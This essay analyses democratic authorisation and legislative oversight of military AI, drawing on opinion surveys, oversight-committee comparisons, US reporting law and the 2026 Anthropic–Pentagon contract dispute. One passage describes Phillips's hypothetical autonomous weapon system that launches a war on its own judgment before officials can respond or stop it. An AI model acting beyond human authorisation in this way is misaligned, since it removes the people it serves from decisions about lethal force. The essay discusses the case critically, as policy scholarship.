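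It is less clear that democratic governance would have supplied what was missing. Congress authorised force in October 2002, and the House of Commons voted for the war in March 2003 by 412 to 149. Both votes rested partly on intelligence that turned out to be wrong. Suchman can answer that she asks for more than a vote. She thinks that militarism and economic interests have historically overridden or shaped democratic expression in the United States, and that Americans demonstrably lack democratic control over foreign policy. But that standard is hard to apply, because her answer gives no way to tell a vote that expresses the public's will from one that powerful interests have shaped.

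A narrower lesson is that consent counts for little if representatives cannot check what the executive tells them. Scrutiny was also slow. Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war did not report until 2016, when it revealed that government lawyers had argued against the legality of the invasion.

The third step is the most contentious. Suchman takes it from the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that the idea of a legal war relies on weapons that people can control, and that no war is controlled enough to avoid destroying civilian life. Suchman concludes that campaigners should look beyond arms control to disarmament, demilitarisation and diplomacy. Someone who thinks a country may sometimes fight to defend itself can reject that conclusion and still accept that controlling weapons leaves the decision to go to war unexamined.

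### Proper authority

Suchman's concern has a much older form in just-war theory, the tradition of thought about when war is morally permissible. It requires a just cause, the right intention, last resort, a reasonable chance of success and proportionate harm. It also requires that a proper authority begin the war, usually interpreted as a state that represents its citizens and that other states recognise.

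In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) asks whether an autonomous weapon could start a war and still meet this requirement. He imagines that a government has switched on a system in peacetime to watch for armed groups abroad. The system combines several pieces of intelligence, detects an imminent attack and determines that diplomacy cannot prevent it. It then sends machines that capture or kill the attackers and spare as many civilians as possible. The system may notify officials, but they have no time to respond and couldn't stop it if they did. The threat is real and the operation is nearly perfect, and Phillips asks, "Who went to war here?"

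If the government did not know about the operation, it is hard to claim that the state decided on it. Phillips concludes that such a system violates the requirement of proper authority. The problem does not arise when commanders send autonomous weapons into a war that people have already chosen to fight.

Phillips thinks that many defenders of such weapons can't claim the state authorised the operation by switching the system on, because they want machines to enforce the law impartially instead of carrying out a nation's political will. He also draws on the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, who divides proper authority into duties to three groups: the people in whose name a state fights, the people it fights to benefit, and the people who will bear the costs. The first two groups are entitled to veto the war. If Kuwaitis had objected to the 1991 Gulf War, for example, that would have been a strong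 sign that the United States was wrong to fight it on their behalf. The system Phillips describes gives nobody an opportunity to object.

Whether this objection defeats the reply depends on how much the state authorised. A parliament that allows a warship's guns to destroy incoming missiles knows roughly what it has agreed to. If it allows software to attack any group anywhere that it classes as a threat, parliament has given away the decision to go to war. Legislatures can also delegate too much to people. US presidents relied on the 2001 vote authorising force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks when they fought Islamic State more than a decade later. So the objection applies to very broad delegation, and autonomous weapons make such delegation more dangerous because they can act before anyone withdraws it.

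Another option is to drop the requirement of proper authority. The political philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that a just war doesn't become unjust because the wrong body wages it. Phillips sees the appeal of this for autonomous weapons, and suggests that a sufficiently competent machine would be unlikely to have started the Iraq War. If proper authority matters only because it tends to prevent unjust wars, a machine that prevented more of them would be an improvement. But better results would not be enough if people also have a right to decide what others do in their name, and democratic authorisation as a standard of legitimacy depends at least partly on that right.

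Phillips expects abundant oversight in large, stable democracies to prevent rash use of these weapons. That assumes the oversight exists, and the record on cyber weapons gives some reason to doubt that it does.

### The general argument

Suchman's argument and the requirement of proper authority share a premise about acting in other people's name. The case for democratic control of military AI can start from it:

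1. A state that uses force acts in the name of its public, which pays for the war and may suffer retaliation.
2. Nobody may do something so serious in other people's name unless those people can authorise and correct it.
3. A large public can do this reliably only through representatives whom it elects and can remove.
4. The choice of weapon and the rules for its use affect who is killed and who answers for it, so a vote on the war does not settle them.
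5. So the use of military AI is legitimate only if representatives have consented to the war, the weapon and the rules, and can scrutinise and punish those in charge.

Meeting the requirement for legitimacy does not make an attack right, because a parliament could perform all four acts and still authorise something terrible.

The fourth premise extends the argument from wars to weapons. *How to Engage the Public* (2015) defends it with the history of the 20th century, in which decisions to develop new weapons exposed soldiers and civilians to new kinds of suffering. But few would expect a vote on every new rifle, so the premise needs a test for when a weapon is new enough to require one. Software makes that test harder to define, because an update could turn a drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked into one that searches for other vehicles. A legislature could address this by approving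 functions, such as choosing human targets without an operator, instead of particular products.

Taken strictly, the second premise would deny legitimacy to any force an autocracy used, even against an invader. A defender of the argument could reply that it is reasonable to presume consent in that case, since nearly everyone would consent to being defended from invasion. But the same reasoning would let a democratic government presume consent instead of asking for it, so presumed consent should count only where asking is impossible.

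### People who have no vote

Democratic authorisation gives a say to the public of the country launching the missiles, but not to the people they hit, who have far more at stake. The children killed at Minab, for example, had no representative in Congress. American voters also can't consent on behalf of Iranians, just as an agreement between two people doesn't entitle them to endanger a third.

Giving the other side a vote would not work, because an aggressor's citizens could then forbid its victim to fight back. The better reply is that democratic authorisation determines only who may decide on behalf of the attacking state, and the consent of that state's public is not meant to justify the attack to its victims. Their protection comes from the law of war and from moral limits that no vote can remove. Benbaji's account of authority also includes duties to those who bear a war's burdens.

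Representatives can still take account of people who did not elect them by hearing foreign witnesses, requiring the armed forces to publish civilian deaths, and paying compensation under a scheme such as Crootof's war torts. But they have little incentive to do so, since the victims can't vote them out. Weapons that keep a country's own soldiers out of danger may weaken that incentive further, because voters pay more attention to a war when their relatives are dying in it. Outside bodies, such as the UN investigators who examined the Minab strike, therefore remain necessary.

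### Majorities that approve atrocities

The political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a laboratory in Syria. A nuclear weapon would have been twice as likely as a conventional one to destroy it, but would have killed 25,000 civilians instead of 100. According to a reader's comment on Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), 39% preferred the nuclear strike and 52% were willing to approve it.

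If a majority would approve that, its consent can't be enough to make an attack legitimate, and the general argument doesn't imply that it is. A massacre would still be unlawful if a majority voted for it, and the soldiers who carried it out would still be guilty. Scrutiny afterwards also gives representatives a chance to reverse a decision that they or the voters made in anger.

Taking decisions away from the public does not reliably prevent atrocities either. The Duck of Minerva post by the political scientist Charli Carpenter cites research on torture under President George W. Bush. His administration used torture even though a majority of Americans opposed it throughout his years in office, including when pollsters described scenarios that favoured it.

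### Whether electing the executive is enough

Voters choose a president or prime minister knowing that this person will direct the armed forces. A defender of executive power can argue that voters have therefore already authorised that person's military decisions, and that a further vote in the legislature adds delay but little legitimacy. The executive also has the relevant intelligence and can act quickly.

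An election is a poor way to authorise a weapon, though. It covers hundreds of issues and comes only every few years, and an American president in a second term cannot be re-elected. Relying on elections also leaves the executive to assess its own conduct. In 2003 the governments that wanted to invade Iraq also controlled most of the evidence about Iraqi weapons, and the public learned of the plan to monitor UN delegates only because Gun broke the law.

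Legislators were also misled over Iraq, so the case does not show that a legislative vote is a sufficient safeguard. It is a reason to have a separate body with its own access to information and the power to impose sanctions, though secrecy often prevents this kind of oversight.

Speed is a good reason to delegate some decisions, since no parliament can meet while a missile is in the air. But armed forces take years to develop weapons and months to write rules for them, so a government can rarely cite urgency as a reason to avoid a vote on either. A legislature can also authorise the executive in advance to respond quickly, within limits that the legislature sets. It can later tighten those limits or withdraw the authority.

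### Authorisation and approval

Authorisation is an act by people with the standing to perform it, whereas approval is an attitude. Measuring approval shows only how legitimate people perceive a policy to be. A policy can have approval without authorisation, or the reverse.

In autumn 2025 US forces were attacking suspected drug boats near Latin America. Task & Purpose's *62% of Americans support military action against suspected drug traffickers, survey finds* (2025) reports that 62% of roughly 2,500 Americans surveyed approved of using military force against suspected traffickers. The number of strikes rose from nine to 15 during the survey. Congress had not voted to authorise any of them, and the survey result could not replace that vote.

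In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a $1.15 trillion defence bill by 216 to 212. One section would create a joint programme with Israel to develop and integrate military technologies, including AI. Two members, one from each party, tried and failed to remove it. In August 61% of 1,217 likely voters opposed the proposal, according to Common Dreams' *'Flashing Red Warning Sign' for Lawmakers* (2026). Two campaign groups commissioned the poll, and Republicans' answers depended on the question. Republicans supported the provision by 16 points, but when asked without further context about special access for foreign militaries, they opposed it by 62% to 27%.

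The House vote was one step in authorising the programme, since the Senate still had to agree. The poll did not invalidate that vote, because representatives may sometimes decide against public opinion, provided that voters can find out and hold it against them. A legislature that constantly defied public opinion on questions of war would have a weaker claim to act in the public's name.

### What surveys find

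*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports one of the broadest recent surveys of opinion on military AI. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the machine. Respondents also rated their agreement with several statements, including that a machine must never decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control.

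The table gives average scores for three of the uses and for that statement.

| Country | Analysing satellite images | Identifying targets for air strikes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
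| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Yet people in all nine countries also agreed, usually strongly, that machines must never decide life and death without human control. Part of the explanation may be that the question described a *defence* system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield, which sounds more acceptable than a weapon sent out to find targets. Some respondents may also have assumed, much as Wood does, that a person controlled the system even if nobody intervened in each attack.

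General attitudes to AI predicted support better than moral views about autonomous weapons did. People one standard deviation more convinced that AI benefits society rated the six uses 0.63 points higher on average, while people one standard deviation more willing to accept military force rated them 0.23 points higher. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy barely changed the overall rating, though it lowered the rating of the autonomous system by 0.17 points. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that everyday experience of AI may matter more than fear of killer robots.

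The averages probably make the public look somewhat more favourable than it is, because they leave out respondents who said they could not assess any of the six uses. The share of such respondents ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People with stronger principled objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to be in this group.

Experiments show how much opinion can change with the facts presented. For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022 about an imaginary UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. They asked whether the commander should attack a suspected training camp with a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Without information about accuracy, only 7% chose the autonomous drone.

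Other participants read figures for the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents. When the autonomous drone's risk was slightly lower, the odds that people would choose it were about ten times as high as when the risks were equal. A larger advantage had no significant further effect. Telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths also had no significant effect, although in a separate survey 57% thought it would be harder to establish legal accountability for an autonomous drone.

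Much of the initial opposition seems to come from doubts about accuracy. In another sample, people estimated that the autonomous drone would misidentify its targets about 55% of the time, compared with 37% for the remote-controlled one. Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed?*, similarly suggest that attitudes to new weapons may reflect uncertainty about effectiveness as much as moral qualms. A later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China found that information about targeting risks affected people similarly in all four countries, as Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*

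The results of the nine-country survey and the drone experiment are fairly consistent. People in both studies were uneasy about machines that kill without supervision, but in the experiment most of that unease disappeared once people believed the machine would kill fewer civilians by mistake. The 7% figure is compatible with the survey's higher ratings, because people who find an autonomous weapon acceptable may still prefer a weapon with a pilot.

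### Why a poll is not consent

The wording of a question can determine whether a poll finds majority support for autonomous weapons. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that in a 2015 experiment by Michael Horowitz, support was 61% when the weapons were presented as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives, but 41% when they were presented as offensive and no more effective. Carpenter objected that the experiment tested only reasons to support the weapons. It included no scenario in which they malfunctioned or killed civilians. When Horowitz asked about the weapons without describing their use or effectiveness, 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure.

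Carpenter's objection is fair if the aim is to find out what the public thinks now. But answers to a question without context are also limited, because they depend on people's own assumptions about accuracy, which may be wrong. Neither kind of question shows what voters would decide after hearing the evidence on both sides.

Events and small changes of wording matter too. The Americans in the nine-country survey rated the use of AI to identify air-strike targets 4.85 out of 7 on average. Ipsos finished questioning them two days after the Minab strike. In mid-March, after reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's AI in Venezuela and Iran, a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults asked about using AI to *select* military targets. A slight majority was opposed and 36% were in favour (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). The polls also used different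 methods, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the wording and how much from the war.

Consent also requires some idea of what one is agreeing to, and many people judging military AI know little about it. In a September 2026 survey that Mother Jones describes, only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the Iran war, and four in ten had heard nothing.

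Legislators can be ignorant too, and many who funded Maven may have known no more than their voters. Even a badly informed vote is a form of consent, though a defective one, because legislators vote on a particular text, can demand information and amendments first, and put their names to the result. If the weapon turns out badly, they can withdraw permission, and voters can remove them. Someone who tells a pollster that an AI-controlled defence system is appropriate hasn't consented to anything, because they haven't agreed to a particular system or set any limits, and they have no way to change the decision later.

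Polls can still inform those who do decide. They may also matter in law, because the Martens clause, a provision in law-of-war treaties, refers to the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite polls such as the one in Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019), in which 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed such weapons and 22% supported them. Carpenter argues that conscience concerns people's moral reasons, which a percentage does not reveal. In her 2013 survey, she asked Americans to explain their answers. Most supporters wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles and fears about what the machines might do. A legislature deciding whether to allow a weapon could use such answers, for example by attaching conditions that address the most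 common fears.

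## Whether legislatures can see what they are meant to oversee

Legislators can scrutinise military AI only if they know how the armed forces use it. Governments classify much of that information, and even the people who run an AI system often can't explain its results. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this combination a "double black box" in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* and in a 2025 book of the same name.

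### How the double black box affects each overseer

The complexity of an AI model hides its reasoning even from people inside a secret programme, which makes the programme harder to oversee than one that relies on human analysts. A legislator with access to classified material can ask analysts for their reasons, but officials can't fully explain the model's. Independent researchers could look for the answers by testing a public model, but they have no access to a secret one.

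Deeks argues that Congress has too few staff and too little technical expertise for this work, and that it gets most of its information from the executive it is supposed to check. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel's (2025) review of Deeks's book, adds that legislators may therefore not know how much autonomy a weapon had, why it failed, or whether an intelligence report came from an AI tool, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. After the Minab strike, House Democrats knew that missiles had hit a school but had to ask the Pentagon whether Maven had helped select it.

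Courts are in a weaker position. They must wait for someone to bring a case, and then they usually defer to the executive on national security, according to a lecture by Deeks described in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026). People harmed by a secret programme may never learn enough to sue.

Government lawyers see classified plans before an operation starts, which gives them a better chance to stop an unlawful one. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* describes a hypothetical case in which the lawyers who assessed the raid on Osama bin Laden had to judge the AI tools that found him as well as the evidence. A contractor might have trained those tools on data the lawyers could not trace. Some laws also assume that a human will make a particular judgment, so it may be unclear whether software is allowed to make it.

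Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, can demand internal records. But those records may not show whether a wrong recommendation came from bad data, a flaw in the model or an officer's misuse of it. Inspectors general also belong to the executive branch, and a president can dismiss them.

The second box, the opacity of AI models, may matter less than the metaphor suggests. If the anonymous officials' account of Minab is right, the error began with an old database entry that nobody had corrected. An overseer could have found it by asking when someone had last checked the entry, without understanding how Maven ranks targets. Opaque models make some errors impossible to trace, but overseers can still ask who tested a system, what data it uses and who checks its results.

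### Deeks's remedies

Deeks's main proposal in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023) is a law on high-risk uses of AI in national security, based on the statute that governs covert action (operations whose sponsorship the government intends to conceal). The president would have to approve each high-risk use personally. Deeks prefers procedural rules because legislators can agree on these more easily than on what AI may do.

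The book also proposes a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, a duty to notify Congress of certain decisions made with AI, and a joint congressional committee on AI, with a permanent staff to provide the expertise members lack. Deeks also wants the executive to review high-risk tools across agencies and to tell the public how it tests its data and trains users to avoid automation bias. She looks to American states, foreign allies and technology companies as further checks on the executive, because they sometimes see secret work and the government needs their help.

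Patel doubts that companies eager to sell AI to the military will restrain it. Her more serious objection is to the notification model. Laws on covert action are written for distinct operations that can be reported, but software that supports commanders may run continuously. In a war as fast as the one with Iran, a notice for each target would overwhelm any committee, while a single notice that Maven was in use would reveal very little. Congress could instead require a notice when a system gains a new function or when commanders allow it to propose a new kind of target.

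LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes a stricter rule under which Congress would designate certain high-risk areas and the executive would need congressional approval before deploying AI in them. This would add a consent requirement to disclosure, but legislators would still need enough information to know what they were approving.

### Six oversight bodies compared

Many democracies already have committees that hear secret evidence. Samarjeet Malik and colleagues examined six such committees in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, which found that no legislature had reviewed an autonomous cyber weapon before it acted. They scored each committee on whether it has a statutory right to classified material, can compel evidence, can meet in closed session, can publish findings, and has a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations. Five of the six met the conditions on access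 and closed sessions, so most initially looked ready to oversee such weapons.

Malik and colleagues got a different result when they asked whether each body could lawfully be notified of a specific operation that was under way or about to begin. They concluded that at most one could.

| Body | Right to classified material | Obstacle to notice of a particular operation |
|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | The committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the operation is no longer under way |
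| US congressional intelligence committees | Yes | None for covert action, but military operations follow other rules |
| Indian Standing Committee on Defence | No | It has no right to classified briefings |
| German Parliamentary Control Panel | Partial: the executive must inform it but may refuse | It oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| French parliamentary intelligence delegation | Yes | The law withholds ongoing operations and the instructions given for them |
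| Australian intelligence and security committee | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |

Malik and colleagues think this pattern results from a political bargain. Governments agreed to share secrets with legislators on condition that they did not interfere with ongoing operations. The same statutes therefore often give legislators access to classified material but withhold information about the operations that a notice would describe.

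Australia and France exclude operations from oversight outright, and France also excludes the orders that authorise them. In Britain the executive has a veto, so the prime minister can block scrutiny of his or her own government. In Germany the main problem is that the panel's remit doesn't cover military cyber forces.

Canada, which was not one of the six, offers a model for reform. A minister can stop its committee of parliamentarians from reviewing an ongoing operation if the review would be harmful, but the minister must give reasons, and the veto ends when the operation does. This protects secrecy when it is most needed without letting the government avoid review permanently. The time limit would help less with a system that runs continuously, because a government could describe its use as one ongoing operation.

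The scores are the researchers' own reading of the statutes. To check them, Malik and colleagues had three separate instances of a language model score the same bodies. The instances agreed closely with each other overall (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but poorly on whether a body could compel evidence. Their scores matched the researchers' exactly in only 53% of cases and were usually lower when they differed. The instances also rated only the American committees as clearly able to receive the notice, and Germany's panel as "partial". This is modest support, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Nobody has tested the German or French rules on a military cyber operation.

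The comparison applies only partly to drones, missiles and targeting software. A rule that bars a committee from examining ongoing operations would cover an intelligence agency's secret drone strike as much as a cyberattack. But armed forces usually operate drones and missiles, and defence committees oversee armed forces, while only India's body among the six is a defence committee. Germany's low score, for example, describes one panel and not the whole Bundestag, which must approve armed deployments abroad. The study shows that access to secrets doesn't guarantee access to operations, but it doesn't show how many legislatures could receive notice of an autonomous drone.

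### Notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify an oversight body within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber weapons. The duty would cover offensive weapons that can start an operation without a human approving each engagement and that might affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools would be exempt.

The notice would identify the range of targets and the foreseeable harm to others, and confirm that officials had assessed proportionality and established which unit and commander were responsible. The committee would not receive the underlying intelligence, but in closed session it could question the people who carried out the internal review. An official can easily write a reassuring summary of a review that never took place, but several people would find it much harder to invent consistent answers about which records they read and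 what they weighed. The committee would then publish a redacted finding.

The original design has a weak trigger because the duty arises only once the government itself has established command responsibility. An executive could avoid the duty by never making that finding. Under the paper's definition, command responsibility requires that the commander knew or should have known what kinds of acts the system would carry out and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its unlawful use. Few governments would put that on record about their own commander, which makes avoidance even more likely.

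Malik and colleagues recognise that an executive could withhold the finding, so they would attach the duty to the authorisation itself. The committee would receive the record within 72 hours, even where the law now excludes ongoing operations. A minister could delay the committee's review, as in Canada, but would have to give reasons and let the review proceed once the operation ended.

That is a better trigger, though the executive would still decide whether a weapon counted as autonomous and whether an operation counted as defensive. A cyber weapon can also do its damage long before 72 hours have passed.

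### One weapon and the American reporting rules

The United States already requires many reports on military operations. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons would apply to an autonomous munition like the one in the radar example. The Congressional Research Service explains that three senior officials must approve such a project before formal development begins, and three must approve the weapon before the armed forces field it. All of them belong to the defence establishment, so Congress has no vote at either stage.

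The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* describes a recent law requiring the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must include a description of the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. If a project goes through the review as normal, the committees may not hear of it until the next annual report.

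That report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, refused or exempted from review, and those still under review, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*. The main text must be unclassified, but the Pentagon may add a classified annex. The law describes a report on "approval and deployment", but the items it lists do not include how often the armed forces used a weapon or what it hit.

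Suppose next that an officer launches the munition against enemy radars during a war. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires written notice to the defence committees within 48 hours after a "sensitive military operation". Such operations include attempts to kill or capture specific individuals, operations in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners, and rescues. A search for radar trucks might not qualify unless the Pentagon treated it as self-defence. A strike on a named militia leader would qualify, but the law does not require the Pentagon to disclose in the notice that the weapon selected its own target.

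The armed forces might also use a cyber weapon to disable the radar network before the munition arrives. That weapon would not appear in the annual report, however autonomous it was, because the directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities. Other rules would apply to it:

| Event | What the defence committees receive | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Officials approve or refuse an autonomous weapon | An entry in a report | Once a year until the end of 2029 |
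| The deputy secretary waives the review | A notice with reasons | 30 days after the waiver |
| Forces carry out a sensitive military operation | A written notice | 48 hours afterwards |
| Forces use an approved cyber weapon | A written notice | 48 hours afterwards |
| Forces conduct offensive or significant defensive cyber operations | A briefing on all of them | Every three months |

Malik and colleagues mention the quarterly briefing and conclude that Congress receives no separate record of each military cyber operation. They overlook two provisions of the U.S. Code. One requires notice within 48 hours after a sensitive cyber operation, such as an attack with a medium or high risk of collateral effects on a country that the United States is not openly fighting. The other requires notice within 48 hours whenever the armed forces use an approved cyber weapon. Both exempt covert action, which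 the intelligence committees oversee. American law is therefore closer to the 72-hour proposal than the paper suggests, although the deadline runs from the weapon's use rather than its authorisation.

Even a diligent committee would struggle to reconstruct the attack from these reports. It might have one year's entry about the munition and the next year's notice about the cyber weapon, with nothing to connect them. If an officer had used Maven to find the radars, none of these rules would specifically require the Pentagon to say so.

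### Whether legislators have reason to look

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators routinely inspect what the executive does. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for citizens, interest groups or journalists to raise a problem. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols take a lot of time and often find nothing wrong.

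Fire-alarm oversight works well when the people a policy harms can reach a legislator. A family in Minab can't call a congressional office the way a farmer who loses a subsidy can, and the officers who know what happened may face prosecution for disclosing secrets. According to Military Times, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said at the September hearing that information about military AI had often come from investigative journalists and whistleblowers rather than from governments. Journalists and whistleblowers are more likely to expose a disaster than a slow rise in a system's error rate.

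Legislators may also be reluctant to scrutinize military AI. Deeks notes that both American parties believe AI will be vital in competition with China. A member of Congress who asks whether a weapon needs more testing risks seeming to slow the country down.

Malik and colleagues hope their 72-hour notice would alert the committee when a short, specific inspection is worthwhile, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this. Existing notices give reason for caution, because researchers have found lasting weaknesses in how the American intelligence committees use the powers they already have.

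Congress can also have others inspect on its behalf, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive. The GAO reviewed the Pentagon's work on responsible AI in October 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

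The auditors also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and officials on four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But the audit found these problems without requiring anyone to explain how an algorithm worked.

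### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon's programme to reduce civilian harm is a case in which Congress had both a law and a warning. The department launched it in 2022 after years of civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its specialists might watch who goes in and out of a building to check that it is a military headquarters and not a school, or suggest a smaller bomb.

In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026) reported on how far the department had carried out its plan of 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, senior officials proposed to cut or abolish much of the programme. Hegseth announced no decision, but parts of the department began to act as if he had approved the proposal. By the plan's deadline at the end of September 2025, the department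 had not fully implemented any of the objectives.

The steering committee had stopped meeting, and many specialists had left or moved to other work. The Army had stopped funding a data platform, due to start operating in October 2025, that would have standardised reports of civilian harm. Without such records, it is harder to tell whether mistakes are more common when software recommends the target. The Army had also stopped funding instructors who trained staff to challenge a plan's assumptions, a safeguard against misidentifying targets.

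Some of these failures predated the cuts. The steering committee had waited until December 2024 to say which offices were responsible for each action, and it had relied on those offices to report their own progress. The Joint Staff disputed these criticisms but, according to the inspector general, provided no new evidence.

Federal law requires the department to have and follow a civilian-harm policy and to run a centre for civilian protection. The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with the policy and recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but can't force the department to act. The under secretary for policy said no plan was needed, and the recommendation remained unresolved.

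The report appeared on a Wednesday, and by Friday members of the House Armed Services Committee were questioning the Army's leaders about it. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Army Secretary Dan Driscoll of breaking the law. Driscoll replied that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm and attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation. This was fire-alarm oversight, and it came more than a year after the cuts began and 11 weeks after the Minab strike.

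Members of Congress had enough information to ask questions a year before the hearing, so secrecy does not explain the delay. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the requirement to run the centre, and its June budget estimates included cuts to the programme's funds and staff.

Congress can't count on the inspector general to issue such a warning every time. The office began the review on its own initiative in late 2024. The administration then suddenly dismissed the inspector general, and the successor's earlier links to Trump raised doubts about the office's independence, according to Just Security. The office still published a critical report.

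All the military commanders Hegseth polled on the cuts also opposed them, according to ProPublica reporting discussed in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026). The programme had shrunk from more than 150 specialists to about two dozen. Under pressure from senior officers, the Pentagon drew up a proposal to restore it to about 70, but Hegseth had not approved it by the end of August.

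## Whether the executive, the legislature or the supplier may set the limits

Congress often learns late how the armed forces use AI, but the companies that build it can set conditions on its use when they sell it. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over two such conditions, and the dispute became an argument about who may restrict the military use of AI when Congress has not.

### Two limits and a deadline

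American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time neither limit caused trouble. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists among the undisputed facts a Top Secret clearance for Anthropic's facilities and a July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million.

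That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses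 the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out and used it in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February.

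### What OpenAI agreed to

Also on 27 February, Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines: its AI may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

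The contract language that OpenAI published is looser than its red line on weapons. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The US directive on autonomy in weapons requires appropriate levels of human judgment but not human approval of each target, so the prohibition might not cover a weapon that passed the Pentagon's own review. The prohibition also does not stop an officer from using the model to rank targets, as Maven used Claude.

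OpenAI relies on technical safeguards to close this gap. Its models run only in the cloud, it can run and update software that detects forbidden uses, and its own security-cleared staff stay involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. That is plausible for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a connected weapon could receive targets from a model in a data centre.

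On 2 March the parties added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use the service. OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen it. But the published clause gives a date only for the directive, not for the "law, regulation, or Department policy" that determines when a human must have control. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, but The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof that the limits hold.

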